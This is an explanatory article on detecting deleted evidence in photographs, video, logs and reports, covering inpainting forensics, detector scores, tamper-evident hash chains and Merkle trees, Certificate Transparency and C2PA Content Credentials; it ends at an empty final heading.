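# Detecting the removal of evidence from images, recordings and documents

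## What removing evidence means and how it can be detected

Subtractive manipulation changes what a record shows by removing true content. For example, someone could erase a woman standing between two men in a photograph taken outside a warehouse and fill the gap with more of the brick wall behind her. Viewers would conclude that only the two men were there. Additive manipulation inserts false content. If the woman had spent that day at home, an editor could paste her into a photograph of the two men, and viewers would conclude that she was with them.

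Much of the recent work on manipulated media concerns AI-generated content, and the removal of evidence does not fit neatly into it. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines synthetic content as information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms". The doctored warehouse picture probably meets that definition. If someone deletes one line from a visitor log by hand, the log meets it only with some stretching, if at all, because every remaining line is authentic.

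Many edits both remove and add content. If the editor covers the woman with a different woman, the picture loses a true fact and gains a false one. *ManipShield* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) has separate categories for adding, removing and replacing in its collection of about 455,000 AI-edited images. Other collections focus mainly on replacement. Of the eleven editing techniques in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026), nine replace an object, one removes an object and one inserts one, and a replacement can be as slight as swapping one cat for another. A high average score on such a collection is weak evidence of how well a detector finds removals that leave no new object behind.

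### Four things that people remove

The afternoon at the warehouse could leave several records besides the photograph, and each has something in it to take out:

- **People or objects in images.** The woman in the middle of the photograph.
- **Spans of time in recordings.** The four minutes of security video in which she arrives and talks to the two men.
- **Entries in records.** The line in the door log for her key card.
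- **Facts in summaries or reports.** Her warning about a blocked fire exit, which a manager leaves out of his account of the day.

Unlike the other three, the manager's report doesn't require anyone to tamper with an existing file. He leaves out a relevant fact so that his reader forms a false belief, which is a deceptive omission. If he forgot the warning, or an AI system dropped it when condensing his notes, the omission is accidental, though the reader ends up with the same false belief. Summaries are also meant to leave things out, so a checker learns very little from the length of what is missing and has to judge whether the missing fact mattered.

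Several ordinary practices resemble subtractive manipulation but need to be distinguished from it. Deletion, in the narrow sense, removes something from inside a record and closes the gap, while cropping cuts from the edge. If the woman had stood at the far left, the editor could have cropped her out without painting any new pixels. Photographers crop pictures all the time, so signs of a crop reveal almost nothing about motive. Selective quotation keeps genuine words but drops the ones that qualified them, so that "I would sign this if the exits were clear" becomes "I would sign this". NIST mentions a similar case, in which legitimate content passes every technical check but misleads because someone has taken it out of context.

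Lawful redaction hides content under a rule and normally marks the gap with a black bar or a note of the reason. The reader can then see that something is missing, which a person who removes evidence to deceive wants to prevent. Accidental loss covers failed disks, overwritten tapes and files that lose information when they are transferred. Social media platforms, for example, often strip the metadata from uploaded photographs, sometimes to protect users' privacy. A gap in a file can look the same whether a person or a fault produced it. Technical methods can at best establish that content is missing, so investigators need other evidence to establish who removed it and why.

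### Why a removal is harder to examine

An examiner can inspect a fabricated item directly. If a woman has been pasted into a photograph of several men, the examiner can study her outline, compare her shadow with theirs, or ask her where she was that day. If she has been erased from a photograph instead, nothing in the picture suggests that she was there, so the examiner does not know to ask about her. The examiner can only study the surroundings and whatever the editor put in the gap, and look for differences from another copy.

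The surroundings sometimes reveal a removal, as when a shadow has no object casting it, an answer on a tape has no question before it, or a log jumps from entry 41 to entry 43. To notice these signs, a reviewer needs some idea of what should be there. *AEGIS* (2026), a test of how well AI models analyse doctored scientific images, includes a case similar to the warehouse photograph, in which the middle mouse was removed from a row of three. Even with the altered region highlighted, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, answered that someone had painted over the mouse and changed its appearance. *AEGIS* attributes the error to the region's smooth look and to the model not recognising that an expected object was missing. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is the kind of mistake one would expect if a reviewer works from what is visible.

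Filling a gap in an image is called inpainting. Restorers of paintings did it by hand for centuries. *Image inpainting* (Bertalmio, Sapiro and colleagues, 2000) presented an algorithm that imitates them and lists removing selected objects among its uses. The review *Image Inpainting Forgery Detection* (2023) describes two older families of methods. Diffusion methods extend colours and edges inwards from the rim of the gap and tend to leave a blur. Exemplar methods copy small patches from elsewhere in the same picture, and the copied patches can repeat. Today's generative models produce new texture that fits the scene, using patterns learned from many other images.

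These methods leave different traces than insertion does. *EditSleuth* (2026), a dataset of step-by-step explanations of image edits, lists broken boundaries and inconsistent lighting or shadows as typical of an added object, and blurred or repeated texture as typical of a removed one. The dataset assigns these descriptions by rule according to the type of edit, so they reflect what forensic examiners expect to find and don't measure how often the traces appear in edited pictures.

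Detection also depends on how the software saves the result. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spliced edits from fully regenerated ones. In a spliced edit, only the filled area is new. The pixels around it come from the original file, so the two areas differ in noise and compression. In a fully regenerated edit, the model redraws the whole image. The people and the wall look the same as before, but every pixel may have changed slightly, and the boundary between old and new disappears. Removals from text and logs are even harder to detect, because an editor who deletes a sentence often doesn't need to put anything in its place.

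The retouching of photographs in Stalin's Soviet Union is the classic historical case. The collector David King explains in The Photographers' Gallery's *David King* (2005) that retouchers used airbrush and scalpel to remove condemned politicians from published pictures during the purges of the late 1930s. The Tate, which holds King's collection, names ten men in a group photograph of April 1925; the version printed in 1939 keeps only Stalin and three others. Retouchers also had to fill the gaps. When they removed Abel Yenukidze from another group picture, according to the Hoover Institution, they had to re-create his neighbour's suit. Surviving prints exposed the practice. The Communist International had sent huge numbers of photographs and books to the West in the 1920s and 1930s and could not get them back. Decades later, King bought them from second-hand bookshops and elsewhere and compared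 them with the doctored versions.

### Three routes to detection

The way to detect a removal depends on what it leaves behind. An examiner can look for traces in the file itself, check a signed or logged history of the file, or compare it with a reference copy, meaning an earlier or independent version.

Methods that look for traces need only the suspect file, which is often all an examiner has when a picture's origin is unknown. Forensic researchers call these methods passive or blind. They depend on flaws in the filled-in area or on differences between the original and new material, and better inpainting reduces both.

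A file's history can be checked only if someone recorded it beforehand. The simplest record is metadata, which is information about the file such as its author, when it was created or how it was edited. Anyone who copies the file can rewrite its metadata, so a trustworthy history needs cryptography. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's content. Changing a single pixel of a picture changes its cryptographic hash. Perceptual hashes, also called fingerprints, stay similar when someone compresses or crops a picture, so they are good for finding related copies but poor for proving that two files are identical. A hash stored inside the file offers little protection by itself, because someone who erases part of a picture can compute a new hash for the altered version.

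A digital signature closes that gap. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature gives good reason to believe that the content has not changed since it was signed, but it does not show that the content was complete when signed. Someone who erases the woman and then signs the image has a valid signature on a picture of two people. NIST also stresses that a signature cannot verify the accuracy of the metadata it covers. C2PA, an open standard for signed records of how a file was made and edited, builds on hashes and signatures. Some logs also link each entry to the hash of the previous one, so that a missing entry breaks the chain.

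Watermarks are signals hidden in the content itself. They are usually designed to be robust, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts it as a strength that a watermark can survive screenshots and re-recording. This is a drawback for detecting removals, because a signal built to survive edits may well survive the erasure of a person too. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, concludes that a watermark alone cannot give high confidence that a file is an exact copy of the one its maker marked. Fragile watermarks, which break where someone changes the content, are better for detecting removals.

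A reference copy is the only one of these methods that reliably shows what was removed. It may be another print of a photograph, a backup of a log on a different machine, or the source document for a summary. The method works only if a copy exists out of reach of the person removing the evidence. In 1984 King first saw a Soviet album that its own designer had defaced with ink, and he needed many years to find a clean copy. A mismatch between copies also doesn't show which one was altered. If one print shows three people and another shows two, the third person may have been erased from one or pasted into the other, and only the age or origin of the prints can show which happened.

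### How researchers score a detector

Some detectors only judge whether a file has been altered. Others also attempt localization, marking the pixels, seconds or words that someone changed. Suppose the warehouse photograph has 10,000 pixels and the erased woman covered 1,000 of them. A detector marks 800 pixels as altered, 600 where she stood and 200 on untouched wall.

| Score | What it measures | In the example |
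|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all pixels judged correctly | 9,400 of 10,000 = 94% |
| False alarm rate | Share of untouched pixels marked as altered | 200 of 9,000 = 2.2% |
| Precision | Share of marked pixels that really changed | 600 of 800 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of changed pixels that the detector marked | 600 of 1,000 = 60% |
| F1 | Balance (harmonic mean) of precision and recall | 0.67 |
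| Intersection over union (IoU) | Overlap of marked and changed areas, divided by their combined area | 600 of 1,200 = 0.50 |

F1 and IoU measure the same overlap on different scales, and IoU is lower unless the detector's result is perfect or a total miss. An F1 of 0.67 in one test and an IoU of 0.50 in another may therefore reflect equally good detectors. For judgements about whole files, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered file a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

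False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) points out that flagging a picture that someone only resized, recompressed or colour-corrected can discredit genuine evidence. In the warehouse dispute, a false alarm on the real photograph would help the same people as erasing the woman from it.

Accuracy is the score most likely to mislead, because most of a doctored picture is usually untouched. In the example, a detector that marked nothing would reach 90% accuracy. In *Exploring Dataset Diversity for GenAI Image Inpainting Localisation in Digital Forensics*, Thomson, McKeown and colleagues (2025) used three AI tools to remove things from 20 photographs, producing 240 altered images. They then ran 13 localization algorithms from a toolbox built mainly to find spliced-in material. Average accuracy was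 about 60%, with precision at 13%, recall at 34% and F1 at 18%. Their pixel counts imply that marking nothing would have scored 86% accuracy, and that the algorithms marked untouched pixels slightly more often (36%) than altered ones (34%). On average, then, the marks gave no useful information about where the removal was, even though Thomson and colleagues set the threshold for each pixel using the unaltered original, which an investigator would not have.

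## What theory says about detecting missing records

Deleting a line from a log leaves no filled-in area to study, so cryptographers combine a checkable history with something like a reference copy. An auditor needs to keep only a short code computed from the log somewhere safe, not the whole log. The auditor can use the code to detect that the log has changed, but not to restore a missing entry. Engineers call a log with this protection append-only, meaning that people can add entries but can't delete or change them without detection.

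### Hash chains

Suppose the door log at the warehouse has eight entries for the afternoon, and the fifth records the woman's key card. In a hash chain, the software computes a code for each entry from the entry's text and the code before it:

C5 = H(C4 ‖ entry 5)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Each code depends on its own entry and the code before it, so the last code, C8, depends on all eight entries.

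If the manager deletes entry 5, entry 6 comes straight after entry 4. An auditor who recomputes the next code gets H(C4 ‖ entry 6), which doesn't match the H(C5 ‖ entry 6) still in the log. The manager can repair this by recomputing the codes for entries 6, 7 and 8. The log is then consistent, and nobody could find the deletion by studying it alone. But its last code now differs from the original C8, so an auditor who wrote down C8 that evening can detect the change by comparing the two. This works only if the manager can't alter the auditor's copy.

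Checking a long chain takes a lot of work. To confirm that entry 5 belongs to the log that ends in C8, an auditor has to go through every later entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, report that for a chained log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event is in the log takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB of data. Their design needs about 3 KB because it arranges the hashes in a tree.

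### Merkle trees

In a Merkle tree, the software first hashes each entry separately, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code is left, the root. Below, h56 is the code that covers entries 5 and 6. If the manager deletes entry 5 and closes the gap, the later entries regroup:

| Level | Original log | After the deletion |
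|---|---|---|
| Single entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | h1, h2, h3, h4, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h12, h34, h67 (h8 has no partner) |
| Larger groups | h1234, h5678 | h1234, h678 |
| Root | h12345678 | h1234678 |

The left half of the tree stays the same, but on the right every code above the single entries changes, and so does the root. The manager could change fewer codes by leaving a blank line in fifth place. Then only h5, h56, h5678 and the root would change, and the other eleven codes would stay the same, but the root still wouldn't match the published one. To get the old root, he would need another text with the same hash as entry 5, which a good hash function makes practically impossible to find.

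He can also erase the text of entry 5 but keep h5. The root then matches, but the log has a code with no entry under it, and an auditor who asks for the entry will notice. This makes the method suitable for lawful redaction. If a copy of the entry turns up later, anyone can hash it and compare the result with h5.

The woman can use the same tree to prove that her entry was in the log. Suppose she kept a copy of it. She needs three further hashes, h6, h78 and h1234, which together form an inclusion proof:

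1. She hashes her copy to get h5.
2. She combines h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. She combines h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. She combines h1234 with h5678 to get the root, and compares it with the published one.

The proof takes one hash per level of the tree. Eight entries make three levels (2³ = 8), and a million make about 20 (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With 32-byte hashes, the proof for a million entries is about 640 bytes. If the manager has rebuilt the log without her entry, he can't find hashes that lead from her copy to his new root.

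Auditors also need to check that a growing log still contains its earlier entries, unchanged. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries and now receives the root for eight. She asks for the hashes h1234, h56 and h78. The first two combine into the old root, and all three combine into the new one. Both roots are therefore computed from the same hashes for the first six entries, so she knows those entries haven't changed without reading any of them. If entry 5 had been removed between the two versions, the manager could not supply hashes that fit both roots.

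These methods work only if someone asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach assume an untrusted operator and at least one honest auditor, and they point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper freely with the entries it covers. Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of roots. If they check one in ten, an operator who issues fifty false roots has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. An operator who issues only one has a 90% chance, so sampling is weak protection against someone trying to hide a single event from a single reader.

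An operator can also hide entries without deleting them, by leaving them out of search results. To detect this, Crosby and Wallach propose attaching a summary to every code in the tree. In a bank's log, for example, each code could carry the largest payment beneath it. An auditor who asks for all payments above $10,000 receives the matching entries and the summaries of the branches that the operator skipped. If every skipped branch has a maximum of $10,000 or less, the list is complete. The people who add entries have to label them honestly, and the designer has to choose the searchable properties when the log begins. With similar labels, an operator can delete old entries by agreement and prove that the important ones were kept.

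### Keys that protect the past after a break-in

An intruder who controls the machine that writes a log can recompute its hashes as easily as the logging software can. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed this with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine first shares its starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each new entry, it extends the hash chain and computes a message authentication code from the latest hash in the chain and the current key. Only someone with the key can produce a valid code. The machine then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old key.

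Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 6. He finds the key for entry 7, but he can't run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys. If he deletes entry 5, he can't make valid seals for a rewritten version of the remaining entries. The trusted computer has the starting key, so it can derive all the later ones and will detect the bad seals when it next receives the log.

Bellare and Yee (2001) worked out the general theory of such keys in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, whose first version also dates from 1998. A system is forward-secure if someone who steals today's key still can't forge yesterday's codes. Bellare and Yee defined this property formally, proved that certain constructions have it, and applied these constructions to access logs on machines that intruders might break into.

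The chain and the changing keys only detect deletion. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing it requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They cite Clifford Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The keys also cannot protect anything written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine records and could even log a fake attack hours after the real one.

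### Public logs

Certificate Transparency applies Merkle trees to website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank. An authority that issues a certificate to an impostor, by mistake or on purpose, may want to hide it, so the scheme puts certificates in append-only logs that anyone can read.

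*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes the current revision, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has published as an experimental protocol. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. The operator regularly signs and publishes the root and the number of entries. Monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that website owners did not request. Anyone with a signed timestamp can demand an inclusion proof. If the operator can't produce one after the promised period, the signed timestamp is evidence that the certificate is missing from the log.

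That receipt is an important addition to the tree because, without it, a person whose entry never reached the log cannot prove that she submitted it. The warehouse's door system could likewise send a signed receipt to each visitor's phone.

The IETF is extending the approach to other kinds of records under the name SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. In June 2026 it published Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* as a Proposed Standard. The architecture covers logging signed statements, each from a single issuer, and is meant to let different logging services work together. A software company might log a statement listing the components of each release. Two companion documents were unfinished at the end of that month. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page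 listed a format for receipts as submitted for publication. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (2026), which specifies the messages that programs exchange with such a service, was with the editors. Such a log can reveal that a company's statement has disappeared, but it can't show that the company made every statement it should have.

### What these logs miss

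**Events that never reached the log.** If someone switched off the card reader before the woman arrived, the tree will be intact but have no record of her. Sequence numbers help when the device that observes the event assigns them. If a reader numbers its own swipes, an entry intercepted on the way to the log will leave a gap. A reader that is switched off can't number anything, but a break in regular "still running" entries would show the outage. Certificate Transparency relies on incentives. If browsers reject certificates that have no signed timestamp from a log, an unlogged certificate is of little use to an impostor. A warehouse could copy this with a lock that opens only after the log has issued a receipt. This works for events that need permission, but it wouldn't record a conversation in the yard.

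**Entries cut from the end.** A checkpoint is a signed root that the operator has published. If the last checkpoint came after entry 6 and the manager deletes entries 7 and 8 before the next one, the six remaining entries match it perfectly. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. It suits intruders well, because the newest entries are the ones that recorded the break-in. Ma and Tsudik found that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme misses such a cut while the log is still open, since each seal covers only the entries up to its own and the trusted computer doesn't know how many to expect. (Once the machine has properly closed the log with a sealed final entry, a cut becomes detectable.)

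One solution is to combine all the seals into a single seal that is updated with each new entry, and erase the separate ones. An intruder can't remove the last few seals from the combined one, so a shortened log fails the check. In the basic version, an auditor has to verify the whole log to confirm one entry.

More frequent checkpoints also shorten the exposed period, but they require more communication. Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as a setting that depends on how often one expects break-ins. Certificate Transparency has an exposed period too. A new certificate may wait the full promised delay before entering the log, and the operator may serve a root that is equally old, so a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay before monitors can see it. If an operator promised a delay of 24 hours, the exposed period could last two days.

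**Different versions for different readers.** An operator could maintain two trees, one with entry 5 and one without, and show the first to the woman and the second to the police. Both readers would receive valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat their auditing methods. Their protocol doesn't specify a remedy, so users have to trust each log to some degree. Readers can catch the operator by comparing the signed roots they have received, a practice known as gossip. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries are strong evidence that the operator kept two versions. Crosby and Wallach require people who add entries to pass the resulting roots to auditors immediately. Alternatively, they suggest that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one.

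Outside witnesses can do the comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If readers accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator needs those witnesses' help to maintain a second version, so witnesses that work for the operator add little protection.

If someone destroys a log entirely, a saved checkpoint can prove that a log with eight entries existed, but it can't recover the entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine registers each new log with the trusted computer at the start, so an intruder who deletes the file can't plausibly claim that it never existed. They also suggest that machines exchange their latest chain codes and write them into each other's logs, so that anyone rewriting one machine's log would have to alter the others as well. These codes can't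 restore a log's contents, which requires complete copies. Some Certificate Transparency monitors keep copies of entire logs, and Schneier and Kelsey propose writing the same data to several parallel logs, each protected by a different machine.

### When silence counts as bad news

Most records have no checkpoints or witnesses, so a reader who finds nothing in the files must decide what the absence means. Economists have studied a version of this problem. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analysed sellers who know how good their product is and can show the buyer genuine evidence or keep quiet, but cannot forge anything.

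Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller holds a certificate stating their true quality, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had average quality, 50, every seller above 50 would show the certificate. The silent sellers would then average only 25, so those above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only the worst sellers have no reason to disclose, and buyers treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality. By the same logic, if everyone knows the manager has a door log and he refuses to produce it, they should assume it contains something damaging.

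The argument requires that showing the evidence costs nothing and that the audience can verify the evidence, thinks about the seller's motives, and knows that the evidence exists. Ronald Dye dropped the last condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, a company's manager sometimes has private information, and investors can't tell when. A manager with no information can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have none.

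The sellers show how much room this creates. Suppose that only half of them have a certificate. Of 1,000 sellers, 500 then have nothing to show, and their quality averages 50. Sellers whose certificates say less than about 41 keep them hidden. There are about 207 of these, with an average of about 21. The 707 silent sellers together average about 41, so buyers pay 41 for silence, and a seller with a certificate gains by showing it only if the figure is higher. If p is the share of sellers with a certificate, the cut-off is:

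100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The share of certificate holders who do better by concealing their certificate than by showing it falls to 24% when 90% of sellers have one and to 9% when 99% do. So the worst sellers can still gain by concealing the evidence even when buyers are almost sure that it exists.

Deleting a record moves a person from Grossman and Milgrom's situation to Dye's. If the manager wipes the door log and blames a faulty recorder, his audience can't be sure that there was anything to see. A published checkpoint returns him to Grossman and Milgrom's situation by proving that the log had eight entries. If he can produce only seven, he can't claim that the missing one never existed. His audience still can't tell which fact he is hiding, and he may have an innocent reason, such as a visitor's legal right to have her data erased.

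### How much a missing record should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the woman visited the warehouse on an afternoon when the log has no entry for her. Suppose that she visits on 20% of afternoons, and that the log records 90% of her visits and never records a visit that did not happen. She then makes an unrecorded visit on 2% of afternoons, and 82% of afternoons have no entry for her, so the probability that she came on an afternoon with no entry is 2/82, or about 2.4%.

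Over 1,000 afternoons she makes 200 visits, and the log records 180 of them. The other 20 leave no record, and neither do the 800 afternoons when she stayed away. The probability of a visit, given no record, is therefore 20 out of 820, or 2.4%. As a formula:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.024

If the manager deletes half of the records of her visits without leaving a trace, 90 records survive. That leaves 110 visits with no record, and the probability of a visit rises to 110 out of 910, or 12.1%. An investigator who took the log at face value would underestimate that probability by a factor of five. If the manager deleted every record of her visits, the probability would be 20%, the same as before anyone checked the log, so the log would provide no evidence on this point. In this example, the absence of a record can never make a visit more likely than it seemed at the outset, however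 dishonest the manager is.

If deletions leave visible gaps in the numbering, a missing entry without a gap is again good evidence that she didn't come, even though the deleted text can't be recovered from the numbering. Suppose that each of the 90 deletions leaves a gap, and that faults cause the same kind of gap on 16 of the 800 afternoons when she stayed away but, to keep the sums simple, never on afternoons when she came. On an afternoon with a gap and no entry for her, the probability that she came is 90 out of 106, or 85%. On an afternoon with no gap and no entry, it is 20 out of 804, or 2.5%, which is almost as low as with an honest manager.

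A second recorder also helps, but mainly when the manager can't delete its records. Suppose that a camera he can't touch also catches 90% of her visits, and that its failures are unrelated to the log's. If he still deletes half of the log's records without a trace, there is a 1.4% chance that she came on an afternoon with neither a log entry nor a video. But if the camera saves its video on the same server, and he wipes both records on half of the afternoons when she visits, the chance is 11.2%, barely below the 12.1% with no camera.

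## What provenance standards record when something is deleted

A published root lets an auditor check a whole log, and Content Credentials put a similar check inside a single photograph, recording or document, along with a history of its edits. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which had more than 500 members in mid-2026, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). It lets readers reliably detect that a file has changed since someone signed it. It also includes names for several kinds of deletion, but a tool can comply without using any of them.

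### What a manifest contains

Suppose a news photographer took the warehouse photograph with a camera that supports the standard. When the camera saves the picture, it writes a manifest. In the example in C2PA's *Content Credentials* technical specification (version 2.2, May 2025), a camera's manifest contains information about the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and a hash that ties the manifest to the picture. C2PA calls each of these an assertion. The camera lists the assertions and a hash of each one in a claim, then signs the claim with a secret key.

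A reader's software, known as a validator, can then check the layers in turn:

1. It checks the signature, which shows whether anyone has changed the claim.
2. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim.
3. It hashes the photograph and compares the result with the hash in the relevant assertion.

Signers identify themselves with X.509 certificates, the type that websites use. C2PA (2025) attributes such choices to a preference for established standards over new ones. The manifest can also include "gathered" assertions, which software picked up from elsewhere and the signer does not vouch for. C2PA reminds developers that edits recorded in these assertions are not the signer's own statements.

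The manifest usually sits inside the photograph's file, so the hash has to skip it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the standard, gives an example in which the hash skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960 and covers the rest. Since version 2.2, the standard has also allowed tools to leave the file's ordinary metadata out of the hash. If the camera did this, someone could delete the location from that metadata and the photograph would still pass all three checks.

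For a long video, the software can hash the content in blocks, arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, and include the number of blocks in the signed record. If someone later cut four minutes from the video, neither the hashes nor the length would match that record. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification also covers live video, in which segments can have rising sequence numbers. If a broadcaster numbers the segments consecutively, a missing segment leaves a gap in the sequence.

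When a picture editor opens the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software writes a second manifest. This manifest lists the original as an ingredient, C2PA's word for a file used to make another, and marks it as the parent. The camera's manifest normally stays in the file with the new one, so the history grows with each signed version. The file doesn't keep the original pixels, except in a thumbnail.

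### Erasing a person from a signed photograph

Suppose first that someone erases the woman with software that ignores manifests, and saves the picture with the camera's manifest still attached. The signature and assertions pass, but the third check fails because the pixels have changed. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, which defines a format for reporting such checks, has a separate code for each result, so a report can show that the camera's record is intact but belongs to a different version of the picture.

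The failure doesn't show what changed, since a website that shrank the picture would cause the same failure. But the manifest still contains the camera's thumbnail, and its hash still matches. The thumbnail shows three people, so an examiner who opens it can see who is missing from the picture.

If the editor uses software that supports the standard, all the checks pass. The software signs the picture of two people and records that it opened the camera's original and then edited it. The validator can confirm that this history is intact, but someone has to read the history to find out that the picture differs from the one the camera took.

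Third, the editor may strip the manifest from the file, or a website may do so without anyone intending to deceive. A validator then has nothing to check, and the doctored photograph looks like any other picture without credentials.

Someone who strips a manifest can also attach a new one. C2PA's guidance for developers describes a man who takes a citizen journalist's video of civil unrest, removes her manifest, signs the video himself and presents it years later as recent footage. A news producer searches a store of saved manifests, finds the journalist's manifest, which has an earlier timestamp, and rejects the man's claim that the video is recent. The same search could expose an editor who signed the two-person photograph as if it were an original, if the photographer or her newspaper had saved the camera's manifest in that store.

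### The names for deletion

When an editor does use software that supports the standard, the history is only as informative as the names that the software gives to each edit. Version 2.2 has about thirty, which C2PA calls actions. The following are the most relevant to removals:

| Action | Meaning | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| c2pa.deleted | Deleting areas of the content | Erasing the woman from the photograph |
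| c2pa.cropped | Cropping out areas of the content | Cutting her off at the edge of the frame |
| c2pa.trimmed | Removing a span of time | Cutting four minutes from the security video |
| c2pa.removed | Taking out a component listed as an ingredient | Taking out a logo that an editor had added |
| c2pa.redacted | Taking statements out of a manifest | Taking out the photographer's location |
| c2pa.drawing | Using drawing tools, including an eraser | Painting over the woman by hand |
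| c2pa.edited | Making a general change that affects meaning or intent | Any of the changes to the photograph or video |
| c2pa.unknown | Making a change that the software can't specify | Anything |

Two of the names are easy to misread. Software has to link "c2pa.removed" to an ingredient in another manifest, so the name doesn't fit the erased woman, who was standing in front of the lens and was never a separate file. "c2pa.redacted" applies to the manifest, so an editor's software could record a black bar over her face as drawing or editing, but not as "c2pa.redacted". Someone who searched a collection of histories for these two names would find logos and withheld locations but miss the erased people.

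C2PA also separates editorial changes, which alter the meaning or intent of the content, from non-editorial ones such as noise reduction ("c2pa.enhanced") and re-encoding ("c2pa.transcoded"). Applying this distinction takes judgement. An editor may use the same brush to erase a person, which is plainly editorial, and a speck of dust, which usually isn't, and the software can't easily detect which edit changed the picture's meaning. If the software's maker labelled every use of the brush as enhancement, the record would suggest that a photograph with a person erased still showed what the camera captured.

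When C2PA announced version 2.3 of its standard, it promised more specific details about changes such as resizing, markup and redactions. That version also added support for manifests in plain text documents, which matters because a sentence deleted from plain text leaves little else to examine.

### How little a tool has to record

Software that opens an existing photograph has to record "c2pa.opened" and link to the parent, but it has much more freedom in how it records later edits. For most actions, version 2.2's formal definition requires only the name. The time, the software, a description and the changed region are optional. Apart from the opening entry, the order of the list has no significance. The software also doesn't have to state whether it performed an action once or many times, so a single "c2pa.edited" entry could cover the removal of one person or ten.

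The list of edits may also be incomplete. A tool can set a field called "allActionsIncluded" to true to state that nothing happened to the file beyond the listed actions. If the field is false or missing, C2PA allows readers to assume that there were other edits. The requirement seems to have become slightly stricter in version 2.4. Google (2026) notes in its code for handling these records that a tool must set the field to conform. The tool can still set it to false, however, so a deletion may be missing from the list. Google's definition of an action also has no dedicated field for the changed region.

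The work of creating a manifest also makes histories less detailed. The software has to sign the claim and may need to fetch credentials over the internet, so C2PA advises developers to create manifests as seldom as possible, and only at significant moments, such as when a user exports a finished picture. A manifest may therefore summarise an hour of editing, whereas a hash chain has a code for every entry. If the editor pasted in a second truck, removed it and then erased the woman, the signatures would cover only the versions saved before and after those edits.

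The most detailed example of a recorded removal appears in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper from July 2026 that refers to version 2.4. Someone uses AI to take a tree out of the background of a photograph. The software records that it opened the original, followed by an action with these details:

- **Name:** "c2pa.edited", with the date, the time and the software's name and version.
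- **Source type:** a standard label for content that someone has altered with generative AI.
- **Region:** a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, with its position in the picture.
- **Description:** a sentence ending "original content was a tree that was removed from the background".

The removed tree appears only in the entry's free-text description. Without that description, the same entry could apply to a replaced sign or a repaired patch of sky. C2PA suggests that software could draw the rectangle over the picture to show that the area is AI-generated. Viewers would then know which part of the background to distrust, but they wouldn't learn that a tree had stood there unless the software also displayed the description.

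This is the only removal among the white paper's six examples of marked regions. The others mark content that is present in the finished file: a vehicle that AI placed in a scene, passages that AI wrote in two documents, a replaced face in a video and a replaced phrase in a song. If an editor deletes a paragraph, the region can cover only the point in the new document where the paragraphs before and after it now meet. The specification also lets a tool attach the region to the parent file and mark the missing paragraph or minutes of recording there, but this helps only readers who can obtain the original.

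The white paper also explains how to store the instructions given to an AI system. A prompt such as "Remove the woman in the middle" would describe the edit more clearly than any of the standard's action names. Recording prompts is optional, however, and C2PA warns that they can contain personal information and advises developers to get the writer's consent. The paper is guidance, so a tool that logs the tree's removal only as "c2pa.edited" can still comply with the standard.

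C2PA allows developers to leave out the edited region because not every editing program works on clearly defined regions. This is reasonable for a program that redraws the entire image. It doesn't explain recording an edit under a vague name, because a program with an object eraser can log that someone used it, even if it can't identify exactly which pixels changed.

### When a viewer can see what was there

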